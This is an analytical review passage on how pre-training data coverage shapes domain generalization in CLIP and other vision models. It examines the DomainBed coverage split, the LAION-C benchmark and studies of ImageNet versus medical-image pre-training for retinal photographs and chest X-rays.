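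CLIP does not always generalize to new combinations of familiar styles and objects. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the domains in CLIP's training data and the classes within each domain. CLIP needed diverse training domains to handle either a new domain or a new pairing of a familiar domain with a familiar class. In some cases, it did worse on new pairings than on a domain entirely absent from training. Adding some pictures in the target style to the training data therefore may not help with every class.

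Evidence from combinations of objects is more encouraging. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on images whose combinations of objects never occurred in its training data, and could accurately predict its performance from how often each individual object had appeared there. CLIP can thus handle new combinations of known objects if it has seen each object often enough.

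### How often a model must see an object

The requirement that a concept appear often enough in the pre-training data is demanding. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five pre-training datasets, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including image generators. An image-text pair counted towards a concept only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture.

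Zero-shot classification accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in examples added a similar number of points. The table compares the same CLIP network when trained on CC-12M, which has about 12 million pairs, and when trained on LAION-400M.

| Pairs showing the concept | Trained on CC-12M | Trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 51.8% |
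| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

Between the 1–10 row and the bottom row, the count rises about a thousandfold. Accuracy rises by 31 points with CC-12M and 19 with LAION-400M, or about 10 and 6 points for each tenfold increase in the count. If the trend continued, a concept with 1,000 examples would need about 9,000 more to gain another 10 points with CC-12M or 6 with LAION-400M.

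The zero row is a possible counterexample. CLIP trained on LAION-400M was right more than half the time on concepts that supposedly never appeared in the data. It may have worked them out from related concepts and their names. The search may also have missed examples, so the row doesn't show whether CLIP can recognise objects it has never seen. Udandarao and colleagues leave these concepts out of their main analysis because the counts are noisy.

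Removing the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test sets lowered accuracy but left the trend in place, so near-copies of test images do not explain it. The trend also appeared in a model trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. The trend is still only a correlation, and rare concepts may be inherently harder to recognize. For example, telling a wormsnake from other snakes is difficult even for someone who has seen many of each.

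The researchers also collected test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, and evaluated 40 CLIP models on them. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 37.9% on the rare concepts. Larger models did considerably better. Among models trained on the same two billion LAION pairs, the smallest scored 66.6% on ImageNet and 41.8% on the rare concepts, a gap of about 25 points, and the largest scored 80.1% and 63.5%, a gap of about 17. A larger network can apparently learn more from the same few examples, so the number of examples does not alone determine how well a model learns a concept.

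Switching to a different web dataset may not fill the gaps. The researchers compared four datasets, ranging from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs, and found that their concept counts were strongly correlated, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97. An image may also be of little use if its caption doesn't describe it. For example, a picture of tumour tissue captioned with a conference's name would teach CLIP little about tumours. In 5% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36% of YFCC's, the image and its caption had none of the studied concepts in common.

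### Tests built to lie outside web data

A model trained on the web can do well on a robustness benchmark because the web contains the same kind of picture. ImageNet-C, a standard test, adds blur, noise, weather effects and compression to ImageNet photographs, and LAION contains many blurred and compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with hundreds of small stickers. In CLIP's features, LAION-C was further from LAION than ImageNet-C was, with a distance of about 70 compared with 40 on a common measure.

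The task is to sort the distorted photographs into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing would be about 6% accurate. Nineteen people took the test in a laboratory, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds.

| Model or person | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5% |
| Best human | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average human | 47.0% |
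| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 19.9% |

Large models performed well on distortions that were probably absent from their training data. EVA-G beat the best human by 12 points, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general multimodal models from 2024, beat the average human. This counts against the idea that models can do nothing outside their training data, although only the distortions were new and the objects are very common in that data.

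Web data, too, explain only part of the success. A base-size CLIP transformer pre-trained on LAION scored 36.4%, while an EfficientNet trained only on ImageNet scored 33.2%. A much larger CLIP transformer reached 57.3%.

Some of the success may also depend on shortcuts. The best models beat people by some of their largest margins on pictures where stickers or shapes hid most of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that the models used whatever background was still visible.

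Fine-tuning the larger CLIP transformer on other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions still raised its average accuracy from 57% to 88%. Its accuracy on undistorted pictures was above 99% before and after, so the gain did not come just from getting better at the 16 classes. The distorted pictures contained plenty of usable information that the model could not extract until it had been trained on similar ones.

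Models appear to do worse on unfamiliar content. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) tests whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, can locate kinds of objects that are uncommon in web-scale training data. The best models of the time did poorly, though newer ones may do better. *OODBench* (2026) proposes a mostly automated way to build such tests for these models, because the usual benchmarks assume that test data resemble training data.

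Generalizing to missing domains arguably matters less if developers can add those domains to the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a study of language models, grants that models may be useful in practice even if their generalization is largely shallow, but argues that developers should then be open about departing from the usual assumptions of training and testing. Developers can easily add sketches, since the web has millions of them, but they can't add images from a scanner that hospitals start using after the model's training has ended.

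## DomainBed images sorted by how well pre-training covered them

Retraining CLIP without a domain takes a great deal of computing, and each domain needs its own run. Teterwak and colleagues avoided this retraining on DomainBed by keeping one CLIP model and sorting the test images by how well it had learned them before fine-tuning. If a pre-trained model can approximate the oracle only on images it learned well, methods that stay close to that model should help much more with those images than with the poorly learned ones.

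### Scoring an image against its label

The alignment score of an image x with the correct class y is the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the image and its features for a text naming the class, such as "a photo of a dog":

s(x, y) = f⁰(x) · t⁰(y) / (‖f⁰(x)‖ ‖t⁰(y)‖)

Here f⁰ is the image network and t⁰ is the text network, both before fine-tuning. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Even good matches score low, around 0.26 to 0.28 on average. The model was a vision transformer trained on LAION-400M, and every method in the comparison started from it.

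Another way to measure coverage is to find each test image's closest match in LAION-400M, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues had done for zero-shot CLIP. Teterwak and colleagues found many close matches for DomainBed images, including exact copies, but similarity to the closest match only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. When they split each dataset at a similarity of 0.86, accuracy averaged 76.2% on the images with closer matches and 69.9% on the rest. On VLCS, accuracy was slightly lower on the images with closer matches. Splitting by alignment score produced an accuracy difference of 24 to 29 points for every method they fine-tuned.

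The comparison is uneven because only the alignment score uses the correct answer. Zero-shot CLIP has to pick the class with the highest similarity. For example, if one picture of a dog scores 0.19 with "dog" and 0.12 with "horse", and another scores 0.24 with "dog" and 0.27 with "horse", CLIP classifies only the first correctly, even though its alignment score is lower. Still, a high score usually means that CLIP could already classify the image. Part of the score's success as a predictor is therefore unsurprising, since CLIP mostly still gets the same images right after fine-tuning.

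### The two groups

Teterwak and colleagues checked the labels of random samples of low-scoring images. Many were wrong, so they dropped every image that scored below 0.15. They also dropped images above 0.4, because these often contain the object's written name, which CLIP can recognize. That removed at most 0.15% of any dataset. They set the boundary between the two groups at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise steeply. Picking the boundary this way favours a large difference between the groups, but they published the scores so that others can try other boundaries.

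The lower cut-off also removed many correctly labelled images. VLCS lost 12.4% of its images, but only 9% of the checked images scoring between 0.10 and 0.15 had wrong labels, as did 14% of those scoring between 0.05 and 0.10. The removed images were hard to classify. On SUN09, one of the four VLCS domains, zero-shot CLIP's accuracy was 94.8% on the well-covered images and 77.1% on the poorly covered ones, but 71.0% on the whole domain, so it must have been much lower on the removed images.

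The methods trained on the full datasets, and only the test images were split into groups. The table gives averages over the five datasets. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and uses CLIP's text network to constrain the model's outputs.

| Model | Well-covered images | Poorly covered images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
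| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| All-domain model | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

MIRO gained 10.6 points over ERM on the well-covered images and 5.4 on the poorly covered ones, as expected if staying near CLIP helps most where CLIP is good. Both gains are inflated because ERM used the learning rate that damages CLIP. The gap was largest on TerraIncognita, where MIRO gained 16.9 points on well-covered images and 2.0 on poorly covered ones. On OfficeHome, MIRO gained less on well-covered images (10.7 points) than on poorly covered ones (13.7).

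Zero-shot CLIP got none of the poorly covered images right in two domains, the quick drawings in DomainNet and one of the wildlife cameras in TerraIncognita. MIRO did worse than ERM in both, scoring 3.5% against 5.4% on the drawings and 6.6% against 9.6% on the camera's images. These accuracies are all very low, but they fit the earlier finding that a strong pull towards an ImageNet network hurt performance on cartoons and sketches.

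MIRO also scores 2.7 points below ERM on the poorly covered images in VLCS, but the gap comes from very few images in one of the four domains, Caltech101. Accuracies there move in steps of 6.7 points, which suggests that the domain has only fifteen such images. ERM scored 100% on them and MIRO 86.7%, a difference of two images. MIRO is slightly ahead over the other three domains.

Averaging weights during training, without the MIRO penalty, reached 53.0% on the poorly covered images, about the same as MIRO. Combining the two added roughly four points, so each seems to provide some benefit that the other doesn't.

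### Coverage or difficulty

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what pre-training supplied and fail to learn new features that generalize. CLIPood's accuracy was 27.6 points lower on the poorly covered images than on the well-covered ones, which seems to support this, but many of the poorly covered images are probably just harder. The all-domain model, which trained on 80% of the images in every domain, also did 15.2 points worse on them, even though labels from the target domain should make up for much of what pre-training missed.

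A better measure of what poor coverage costs is how far a method falls behind the all-domain model:

| Dataset | Well covered: CLIPood | Well covered: all-domain | Poorly covered: CLIPood | Poorly covered: all-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 97.7% | 97.8% | 87.2% | 92.9% |
| VLCS | 92.5% | 93.8% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| OfficeHome | 90.9% | 88.5% | 63.9% | 61.9% |
| DomainNet | 78.9% | 81.6% | 33.9% | 48.8% |
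| TerraIncognita | 63.5% | 93.4% | 19.9% | 83.2% |
| Average | 84.7% | 91.0% | 57.1% | 75.8% |
| Average without TerraIncognita | 90.0% | 90.4% | 66.4% | 74.0% |

Over all five datasets, CLIPood trails the all-domain model by 6.3 points on well-covered images and 18.7 on poorly covered ones. Without TerraIncognita, the gaps shrink to 0.4 and 7.6 points. The claim still holds, but in a weaker form. On these four datasets, CLIPood almost matches the all-domain model on well-covered images and falls behind on poorly covered ones, but most of its 23.6-point drop between the two groups also occurs in the all-domain model. The remaining gap comes mainly from DomainNet and VLCS, and OfficeHome has none.

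The score also reflects things other than coverage. Teterwak and colleagues used an object detector and found that smaller objects tended to have lower scores in every dataset except TerraIncognita. In SUN09, for example, low-scoring pictures of cars often show historical buildings, with the car taking up little of the frame. Even if CLIP has learned what cars look like, it may match such a picture better with "a photo of a cathedral".

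Pictures of people dominate the poorly covered groups in both PACS and VLCS. Their low scores are probably due to wording rather than a shortage of people in the 400 million web images, since a caption is more likely to mention a bride or a footballer than "a person". In OfficeHome, the largest classes in the poorly covered group are markers and toys, and "toys" is also a vague description of any particular picture.

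On PACS, the name "poorly covered" is plainly misleading. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classified 905 of the 1,065 images in that group, or 85%. Counts for CLIPood show what fine-tuning changed:

| PACS images | CLIP's errors that CLIPood corrected | Correct answers that CLIPood lost |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 70 of 211 (33%) | 179 of 8,410 (2.1%) |
| Poorly covered | 62 of 160 (39%) | 15 of 905 (1.7%) |

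CLIPood failed to correct most of the errors in the poorly covered group, as Teterwak and colleagues emphasize, but it corrected a slightly larger share of errors there than in the well-covered group. Fine-tuning raised the number of correctly classified images by 47 in the poorly covered group and lowered it by 109 in the well-covered group. At least on PACS, CLIPood learned something from the source domains about images that CLIP had matched badly with their labels.

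Tests with other pre-trained models also suggest that the score reflects how hard the images are. Teterwak and colleagues ran MIRO with weight averaging on OfficeHome and PACS, starting from DINOv2, which learned from images without text, and kept the groups defined by CLIP's scores. DINOv2 scored 87.4% and 58.9% on the two OfficeHome groups, compared with 90.7% and 60.0% for the original model. They attribute the similarity to both models having learned from large web collections, but images that are hard for any model would also produce this result. If the score mainly captured what one CLIP model had learned from captions, the gap between the groups should have been smaller for DINOv2. In an earlier release of the data, *DomainBed-(Easy/Hard)*, the groups were called "easy" and "hard", names that fit at least as well.

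### The wildlife cameras

TerraIncognita's four domains are camera locations. On its poorly covered images, zero-shot CLIP scored 4.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Accuracy can fall below chance because these images were selected for how badly CLIP matches them with the right answer. Training on the other three locations raised accuracy to 16.5% with ERM and 24.9% with MIRO and weight averaging, the best result of any method. The all-domain model reached 83.2%.

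The results behind these averages vary widely by location. At location 46, Kumar and colleagues' two-stage method scored 44.9% and CLIPood scored 8.9%. At location 100, the two-stage method scored 16.7% and CLIPood scored 37.9%. The poorly covered groups are also small. The published accuracies imply that they contain about 18% of the images at location 43 and about 9% at each of the other locations.

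The problem extends to the well-covered images, where CLIPood was still 29.9 points behind the all-domain model and zero-shot CLIP got only 36.8% right. An image can pass the threshold of 0.21 even if it matches "coyote" and "bobcat" about equally well, in which case CLIP can't tell which animal it shows. For these animals, CLIP is a poor stand-in for the oracle even on well-covered images.

The all-domain model trained on pictures from the same camera as its test images, with the same background, which is an advantage that better pre-training could not provide. Wildlife cameras often take several pictures of an animal in quick succession, so a random 80/20 split, which Teterwak and colleagues appear to have used, puts nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which introduced the dataset, split the images more carefully. It held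 out some locations entirely and, at the locations used for training, tested on images from different days.

The label errors suggest the same problem. Teterwak and colleagues checked 100 of the TerraIncognita images that scored between 0.15 and 0.20 and stayed in the test, and found that 23 had wrong labels. If that rate held for the whole group, a model that always named the right animal would score about 77%. The all-domain model scored higher, so it may have reproduced some of the wrong labels after training on neighbouring frames with the same mistake. A sample of 100 is too small to settle this.

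The 58-point gap between the best method and the all-domain model therefore reflects both what CLIP failed to learn about wildlife and the value of having labelled pictures from the same camera. Pictures from three other cameras and 400 million web images were a poor substitute for those labelled pictures.

### Scores above the all-domain model

Several models beat the all-domain model, which Teterwak and colleagues present as an upper bound. On OfficeHome, CLIPood beat it by 2.4 points on well-covered images and 2.0 on poorly covered ones, despite having no labels from the target domain. On the well-covered images in PACS, MIRO with weight averaging scored 98.1% and the all-domain model scored 97.8%. That gap is about five images, because the all-domain model was tested on only a fifth of the data.

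Zero-shot CLIP also beat the all-domain model on the well-covered images in three of the five datasets. On VLCS, it scored 95.9% against 93.8%. This is most likely because training the all-domain model damaged some of CLIP's general knowledge, as plain fine-tuning does, and the extra labels did not fully make up for it.

The all-domain model is a fine-tuned CLIP with more labels, not an oracle. Training it with CLIPood or MIRO would probably raise its score and widen the gaps in the table. A method with a gap of 0.4 points on well-covered images may therefore have more than 0.4 points left to gain there.

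Labelling habits may also explain the all-domain model's lead on VLCS. A street scene can contain both a car and a person, but each picture has only one label. Training on the target domain teaches the model which object that collection's labellers tended to choose, which it could not learn from knowledge of cars and people alone.

### Evaluation protocols that allow for pre-training

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, treat coverage as a leak of information about the test domain. They acknowledge that someone who just needs an accurate classifier should want as much coverage as possible. But when the aim is to compare how well training methods generalize from the source domains, coverage can let a method score well by preserving pre-trained features instead.

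They looked for such leaks by comparing linear probing, which keeps the pre-trained features fixed, with full fine-tuning. Both started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels. On OfficeHome, linear probing scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%, so learning more from the source domains made the model worse. On PACS, the two methods did equally well on photographs, but on sketches fine-tuning scored 77.1% and linear probing 45.9%. In most cases, the more closely the target domain resembled ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning.

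Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from a network pre-trained on images without labels. With such networks, linear probing no longer beat fine-tuning, which they take as a sign of less leakage. It could also mean that the features were less suitable for a linear classifier. With SimCLR, a label-free method, linear probing reached only 11.8% on OfficeHome, far below fine-tuning from the same weights. Pre-training on ImageNet without labels also still exposes the network to photographs.

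Changing the pre-trained network reordered the methods. Fishr ranked third of ten with the usual network but eighth and sixth with two networks pre-trained without labels, while RSC rose from seventh to second with both. Many of the differences are too small to mean much. With the label-free vision transformer, for example, the methods ranked second to seventh were within 0.4 points of one another. SWAD, which averages weights, came first every time, so its advantage does not seem to depend on labelled pre-training. Yu and colleagues left TerraIncognita out of the new rankings because its results fluctuated too much.

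They also address a leak unrelated to pre-training, which occurs when researchers use test data to choose settings. Settings are harder to tailor to several hidden domains than to one. For one group of domains in NICO++, a dataset of objects in different surroundings, choosing settings with test data raised accuracy by about 1.3 points with one test domain and 0.7 with three. They therefore recommend testing each trained model on more than one domain.

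Training CLIP from scratch gives more control over its training data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, a model trained on several styles but no sketches classified 30.1% of the test sketches correctly, compared with 44.3% for one also trained on sketches of the tested classes. These models were small, however, and most developers start from a large model that someone else has trained.

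Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, discuss both the alignment split and the new rankings but use neither. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, ordered by their distance from ImageNet. The distance combines how unusual the images look with how strongly CLIP prefers the new dataset's class names to ImageNet's. Its correlation with performance after fine-tuning was −0.76, compared with only −0.10 for the visual part alone. As with the nearest LAION images, how familiar a picture looks was a poor predictor of accuracy unless its label was also taken into account.

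They also tried to make CLIP forget a domain. They trained a small classifier to tell DomainNet images from random noise using CLIP's features, while training CLIP to make the two indistinguishable. At the same time, they kept training CLIP on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, so the forgetting was only partial. Average accuracy on the 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%.

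After this treatment, Son and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ImageNet. MIRO beat ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet itself, by 74.1% to 69.8%, but on the renditions in ImageNet-R it scored 33.2% and ordinary fine-tuning 52.6%. MIRO may have done badly on ImageNet-R because it stays close to a model that has lost the relevant domains, but the cause may instead be its classifier. Their version of MIRO put a new linear classifier on top of CLIP, while ordinary fine-tuning kept CLIP's text network as the classifier. Other methods with a new linear classifier also did badly on ImageNet-R, and Son and colleagues saw similar drops on unfamiliar datasets before any forgetting.

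## Retinal photographs and chest X-rays: what ImageNet pre-training adds

Even LAION-Natural included photographs of the objects that CLIP later had to recognise in drawings, but ImageNet has no photographs of retinas or lungs. Its photographs usually have one large subject, whereas doctors look for small details in medical images, such as red dots on a retina that indicate diabetic eye disease. Developers of medical classifiers still routinely started from ImageNet weights. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this helped.

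They trained networks on about 250,000 retinal photographs and on 223,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. They trained each network both from ImageNet weights and from random weights. They used two standard networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and four much smaller ones of their own design, called CBR.

They measured AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, which is useful when images without it far outnumber images with it. It also does not depend on the threshold above which a score counts as positive. If all of a model's scores rise equally at a new hospital, its AUC stays the same, but the old threshold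 produces more false alarms.

These are the AUCs for detecting diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist's attention:

| Network | Weights, in millions | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 95.8% | 95.8% |

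On the retinal photographs, pre-training made almost no difference, and a network with a twentieth as many weights as ResNet-50 scored within a point of it. On the X-rays, ResNet-50 averaged 83.5% over five conditions when trained from random weights and 83.2% when trained from ImageNet weights. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pre-training does not significantly help on X-rays either. That conclusion fits the X-rays less well than the retinas, because the small networks gained between 0.1 and 1.8 points on average on X-rays. Most of this gain came from edema, or fluid in the lungs, where CBR-Tiny improved from 84.9% to 89.8%.

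ImageNet weights helped more when there were few medical images. With 5,000 retinal photographs, ResNet-50 scored 92.2% from random weights and 94.6% from ImageNet weights. The gain fell to 1.5 points with 10,000 photographs, 0.4 with 50,000 and 0.1 with 100,000. The two larger CBR networks gained at most 0.3 points, even with 5,000 photographs. Both scored 93.6% from random weights, higher than ResNet-50's 92.2%. Pre-training therefore helped ResNet-50 partly by compensating for the network being too large for the data.

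### What a network keeps from ImageNet

If ImageNet features were close to an oracle's for retinas, a network should keep many of them while it learns the task. Raghu and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to compare each layer's features before and after training. This method looks for combinations of features in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in another. The lowest layers changed least. Networks that started with ImageNet weights stayed clearly closer to their starting features than networks that started with random weights, but only in the lowest two layers (or, in ResNet-50, the lowest two groups of layers).

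ResNet-50's lowest layers changed little during training, whether they started from ImageNet weights or random ones. A layer can stay the same because its features are useful or because a large network can fit the data without changing it, so the comparison with random weights is essential.

In a second experiment, the researchers copied ImageNet weights into the first few layers, filled the rest with random weights, and counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 91%. Copying the first layer gave the largest reduction in steps. Its filters respond to edges and stripes at various angles, and the researchers could replace them with Gabor filters, which are stripe detectors generated from a formula, without losing any of the benefit.

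Some of the benefit comes from the scale of the pre-trained weights rather than from learned features. Raghu and colleagues replaced each layer's ImageNet weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance. This removes everything the network had learned about pictures but keeps the scale of its weights, which affects how signals grow or shrink from one layer to the next. Training still sped up considerably. With 10,000 retinal photographs, ResNet-50 reached 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from rescaled random weights and 94.8% from the real ImageNet weights, so scale alone accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained.

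A better scale makes a network easier to train, but it isn't evidence that the network resembles an oracle. MIRO would preserve the wrong features in this case, because its penalty also covers deep layers whose ImageNet features the retinal task hardly uses. ImageNet features still helped on retinal photographs. When the researchers froze part of the network and trained only the layers above it, frozen ImageNet layers did much better than frozen random ones, though the difference was smaller on X-rays. Fine-tuning the whole network did better still, even with only 5,000 photographs.

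### Data size, architecture and distance from ImageNet

Both datasets in *Transfusion* were large, and all the networks were convolutional. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) used five datasets of very different sizes and tested transformers as well as convolutional networks. They compared starting from ordinary random weights, random weights with the scale of the ImageNet weights, and the full ImageNet weights.

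They also estimated how far each dataset is from ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the means and covariances of the features an ImageNet-trained network computes for the two sets of images. The table lists the datasets from nearest to furthest. Each cell in the last two columns gives scores out of 100 for the random, rescaled and full ImageNet starts, in that order. DeiT-S is a transformer of about the same size as ResNet-50.

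| Dataset | Images | Distance | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | 141 | 66.4 / 63.5 / 79.5 | 57.6 / 60.7 / 82.4 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 91.9 / 93.3 / 95.7 | 90.7 / 89.5 / 94.9 |
| Retinas | 3,662 | 160 | 84.5 / 84.8 / 88.8 | 68.4 / 72.1 / 89.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 79.6 / 79.4 / 80.0 | 74.0 / 73.4 / 79.2 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | 94.8 / 95.9 / 96.0 | 92.1 / 91.6 / 96.2 |

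(The scores are AUC except for skin lesions and retinas. The skin score is recall, the share of cases that the model identifies. The retinal score measures agreement with the true grade of disease and penalizes large disagreements more heavily.)

The table's ResNet-50 results on chest X-rays are consistent with the earlier finding, since the full pre-trained weights added only 0.6 points beyond the gain from their scale alone. The full weights added 4.0 points on the 3,662 retinal photographs and 16.0 on skin lesions. Matsoukas and colleagues therefore describe the 2019 finding as correct but limited to an unusual case, where the dataset is large and unlike ImageNet and the network is convolutional.

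The transformer benefited much more from ImageNet pre-training than the convolutional network did. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it is built to treat neighbouring pixels as related and to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn most of this from data, and a few thousand retinal photographs are not enough. DeiT-S scored 16 points below ResNet-50 on retinal photographs when both started from random weights, but slightly above it when both started from ImageNet weights. Most of the benefit came from the transformer's early layers, which had learned on ImageNet to combine nearby details with the overall picture. This is useful for almost any image, including images of subjects that were not in the training data.

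Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps more when the dataset is small and when it is close to ImageNet. Their comparison cannot separate these effects, because the two datasets furthest from ImageNet are also by far the largest. The evidence for size is stronger, since the experiment with 5,000 to 100,000 retinal photographs changed only the amount of data. Isolating the effect of distance would require equally large samples from all five datasets.

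### Larger pre-training and data from other hospitals

The results so far come from test images held out from the same collections as the training images. Even if ImageNet pre-training doesn't improve accuracy on these images, it could still help on images from another hospital.

Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, tested both. They pre-trained networks on 1.3 million images from ImageNet, on 14 million from the larger collection that contains it, or on 300 million from JFT, a web collection that Google has not released. After fine-tuning on CheXpert, they tested each network on held-out CheXpert images and, without further training, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their baseline was a standard ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, so the table compares kinds of pre-training and does not show how much pre-training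 improves on starting from random weights.

| Network | Pre-training images | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 76.2% | 75.0% |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 14 million | 76.8% | 74.7% |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 300 million | 76.6% | 75.5% |
| Large ResNet | 1.3 million | 76.9% | 75.6% |
| Large ResNet | 14 million | 77.2% | 76.4% |
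| Large ResNet | 300 million | 77.4% | 76.9% |

The modified networks normalize the signals between layers differently. The large one has about 380 million weights, compared with 24 million for ResNet-50.

Increasing the number of pre-training images from 1.3 to 300 million raised the modified ResNet-50's AUC by 0.1 points on CheXpert and by 2.7 on the NIH images. A developer who looked only at CheXpert would have missed this gain in robustness. With ImageNet weights, the modified ResNet-50 scored 0.3 points higher than the standard one on CheXpert but 2.2 points lower on the NIH images, so the same developer would have chosen the less robust network. Larger pre-training made up for this deficit, but it left the modified network only 0.5 points above the standard one on the NIH images.

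The large network also did better on the two other tasks. With the largest pre-training set, it beat the baseline by 1.2 points on British mammograms and 1.5 on American ones. On photographs of skin conditions, its accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 58.7% for the baseline. On photographs from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, which see a different mix of diseases, its accuracy was 28.6%, compared with 22.3% for the baseline. That gain of 6 points is small compared with the drop of more than 35 points for both models.

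Scale may explain why these results are more favourable than the 2019 ones. The largest network in *Transfusion* was about the size of the smallest one here. Mustafa and colleagues found signs that large networks pre-trained on more images keep more of their deep features during fine-tuning. Nobody outside Google can check whether JFT contains medical images, but the 14-million-image collection is public and gave most of the benefit on X-rays.

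### Pre-training on medical images

Another way to close the gap is to pre-train on medical images. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RadImageNet*, collected a dataset about the size of ImageNet, with 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images from 131,872 patients and 165 labels for the findings. Models pre-trained on RadImageNet did better on average than models pre-trained on ImageNet in all eight diagnostic tasks tested. The difference in AUC ranged from 9.4 points on 349 ultrasound images of the thyroid to 0.9 on more than half a million CT images of the head. For detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, it was 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.0.

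Each of these figures is an average over 24 set-ups, which cover four networks, several learning rates and different numbers of frozen layers. The ImageNet models varied more across set-ups, so bad settings lowered their average more. A developer would keep only the best set-up, and the averages do not show which pre-training dataset performs better in that case.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to RadImageNet. Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026), in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, fine-tuned five networks on chest CT, brain MRI and X-rays of bone fractures, with ten runs of each. ImageNet gave the best average result in 12 of the 15 combinations of network and task, including all five on X-rays. RadiologyNET, a newer collection of 1.9 million radiological images, did best in the other three. All three were on CT, which makes up more than half of that collection. Kršul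 and colleagues also cite an attempt to replicate the original RadImageNet evaluation, in which ImageNet did better on most tasks.

In their experiments, a DenseNet initialized with RadImageNet weights did little better than guessing in nine of ten runs on brain MRI. The researchers used one learning rate throughout and scaled every image to suit ImageNet networks, which may have disadvantaged RadImageNet.

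Medical images are also too varied to count as one domain. In *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024), Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 from many starting points, using about 100 training images per class. On retinal photographs, it reached an AUC of 86.4% after pre-training on ImageNet and 78.4% after pre-training on RadImageNet. On optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina, RadImageNet did better, with 96.9% against 92.6% for ImageNet. Both kinds of image show the same organ, but retinal photographs are in colour, like ImageNet's pictures, while OCT scans are grey and look more like RadImageNet's. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) points out that the two datasets also differ in their number of classes, and that RadImageNet is less diverse because its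 images come from a limited number of patients.

Even pre-training on the same kind of image as the target task does not guarantee a better result than ImageNet. For detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, Juodelyte and colleagues obtained 98.4% with a network pre-trained on ImageNet and only 93.3% with one pre-trained on 78,000 other chest X-rays. Pre-training on a mixture of many kinds of medical image did best, at 98.5%. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with all 4,708 training images for the pneumonia task instead of about 200. ImageNet still did better, with 99.3% against 98.4%.

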